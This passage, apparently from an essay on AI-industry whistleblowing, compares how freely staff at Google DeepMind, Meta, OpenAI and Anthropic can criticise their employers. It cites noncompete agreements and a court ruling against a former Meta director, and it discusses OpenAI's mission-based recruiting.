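Differences in how freely people can speak probably matter too. According to Fortune (2025), Google DeepMind reportedly held some researchers to noncompete agreements for six to twelve months while still paying them. Someone still on Google's payroll has a good reason not to criticise it. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta won an emergency ruling barring former director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her critical memoir and exposing her to a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

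OpenAI, by contrast, often tolerated public criticism from its staff, and since 2024 most of its former employees have also been free to criticise it. But more of the petition's signatures came from Anthropic than from OpenAI, so OpenAI's staff were not simply more outspoken than everyone else's.

OpenAI's promises to recruits may also help explain why so many of its former employees have criticized it publicly. It recruited many of them with a mission to make AGI safe and a nonprofit structure meant to protect that mission, so they had more reason than most employees to feel let down. Anthropic made a similar appeal to recruits. It had few public critics while it was small, but it has since grown about fivefold and accounts for three of the six entries for 2026, as many as OpenAI.
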